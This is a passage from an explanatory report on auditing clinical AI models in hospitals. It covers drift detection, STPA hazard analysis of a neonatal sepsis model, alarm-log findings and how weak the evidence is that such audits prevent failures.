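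Nguyen and colleagues tried to build an alarm that responds only to harmful changes. Their method creates many slightly different versions of a model's final layer, all consistent with the training data, and raises an alarm when their predictions on new cases differ from the model's own unusually often. It detected the harmful change in the photographs in 74% of trials with 50 samples. On hospital records from later years, where the model still worked well, it gave fewer unnecessary alarms than the alternatives. Its results on a small heart-disease dataset varied widely between training runs, so a hospital would have to test it on its own data before using it.

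The evidence is more encouraging for large, abrupt changes. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, analysed the records of more than 40,000 patients in Boston from 2008 to 2019. The inputs fell into two clear periods, before and after the hospital adopted a new system of diagnosis codes, and models trained in one period tended to do worse in the other. But the data covered only 12 yearly batches and one major, known change, so the study is weak evidence that such an analysis would give early warning of an unannounced change.

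In the hypothetical hospital, a drift alarm is most useful as a reason to replay cases and look at the affected patients. Staff should test the alarm by running it on the faults in the audit table, including the 10% recalibration.

### Working back from the harm

The audit table starts with the parts and lists what could go wrong with each. *Hazard analysis*, a method from safety engineering, can instead start with possible harms and trace them back to the parts. The National Academies place it first in a safety assessment. Engineers identify what could cause harm, judge how likely and serious it is, design safeguards, write these as requirements, build and test the system, and keep monitoring it. The National Academies also advise that a separate team plan the tests, and that several teams draw up requirements independently to see whether they agree.

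Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to three AI systems. One was an early-warning model for sepsis in premature babies in the Netherlands. The method treats safety as a matter of control, and asks who or what gives instructions and what information comes back. It has four steps, which the invented hospital could follow like this:

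1. Name the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is a preventable death, and the hazard is that a deteriorating patient is missing from the night team's list.
2. Draw who controls what. The model ranks the patients every hour, the team visits the top five, and new test results feed back into the model.
3. Find the *unsafe control actions*. The model could rank a sick patient too low, rank the patient high too late, or drop the patient from the top five too soon.
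4. Work out how each could happen. On Sundays the laboratory runs fewer routine tests, so results age. The model has learned that old results usually mean nobody is worried, and the patient's score falls. The night team takes the lower score as an improvement.

In the Sunday example, each part would pass a test against its own specification. The laboratory keeps to its timetable, the model behaves as it was trained to, and the team follows the list. The remedy is a rule for the whole system, such as showing the age of the newest result beside the score and keeping a patient on the list until a nurse removes them.

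For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives engineers a useful set of questions about whether harm could follow if an action is absent, incorrect, badly timed, out of order, too long or stopped too soon.

In the Dutch case, Rismani and colleagues listed four possible losses: harm to the babies, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and loss of privacy. In one of their scenarios, a doctor doesn't understand the reason for an alarm and orders the wrong test. They also observe that a hospital that requires doctors to follow the system has in effect put the model in charge of them. They add that retraining or wider use can change what an AI system does faster than people update the safeguards, a cause that older versions of the method seldom covered.

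The results of STPA depend heavily on who carries it out. For the sepsis system, the lead author worked mainly from a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developers, then checked the hazards against other research and with experts. Ward nurses might have identified different hazards. Any team will miss some hazards because, as the National Academies note, parts of a machine-learning system rest on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment.

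### Evidence that audits prevent failures

Monitoring has found real problems. Besides the effect of old laboratory results, the logs in Bern confirmed the doctors' complaint that BEACON raised too many alarms just after admission. The first hour accounted for 16.5% of all alarms, and alarms in that hour were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending alerts during that hour. This spared the doctors some interruptions, but it isn't evidence that fewer patients came to harm.

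The Toronto researchers also simulated what would have happened if drift alarms had triggered retraining during the pandemic. They report that retraining raised the model's AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. That is hard to believe, because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. The same model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 across the main diagnosis groups. Even if retraining did improve the model, this was a simulation, and no patient's care depended on it.

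None of these studies compared hospitals that audit their dependencies with hospitals that don't. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that only a few recent reports describe monitoring of clinical AI in operation. Rismani and colleagues show that STPA can be applied to AI and can identify plausible hazards, but not that it prevents accidents. The advice to break inputs on purpose, replay old cases and run silent trials comes from engineering practice and expert judgement. The advice is sensible and much of it takes few resources to follow, but nobody has measured how many failures it would prevent at a hospital like this one.

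The hospital could collect some of that evidence itself. Every few months, one staff member could plant a known fault in a test copy of the system and record whether the others find it, how long they take and which check reveals it. If nobody found the fault within a week, the hospital would know where to add its next test.
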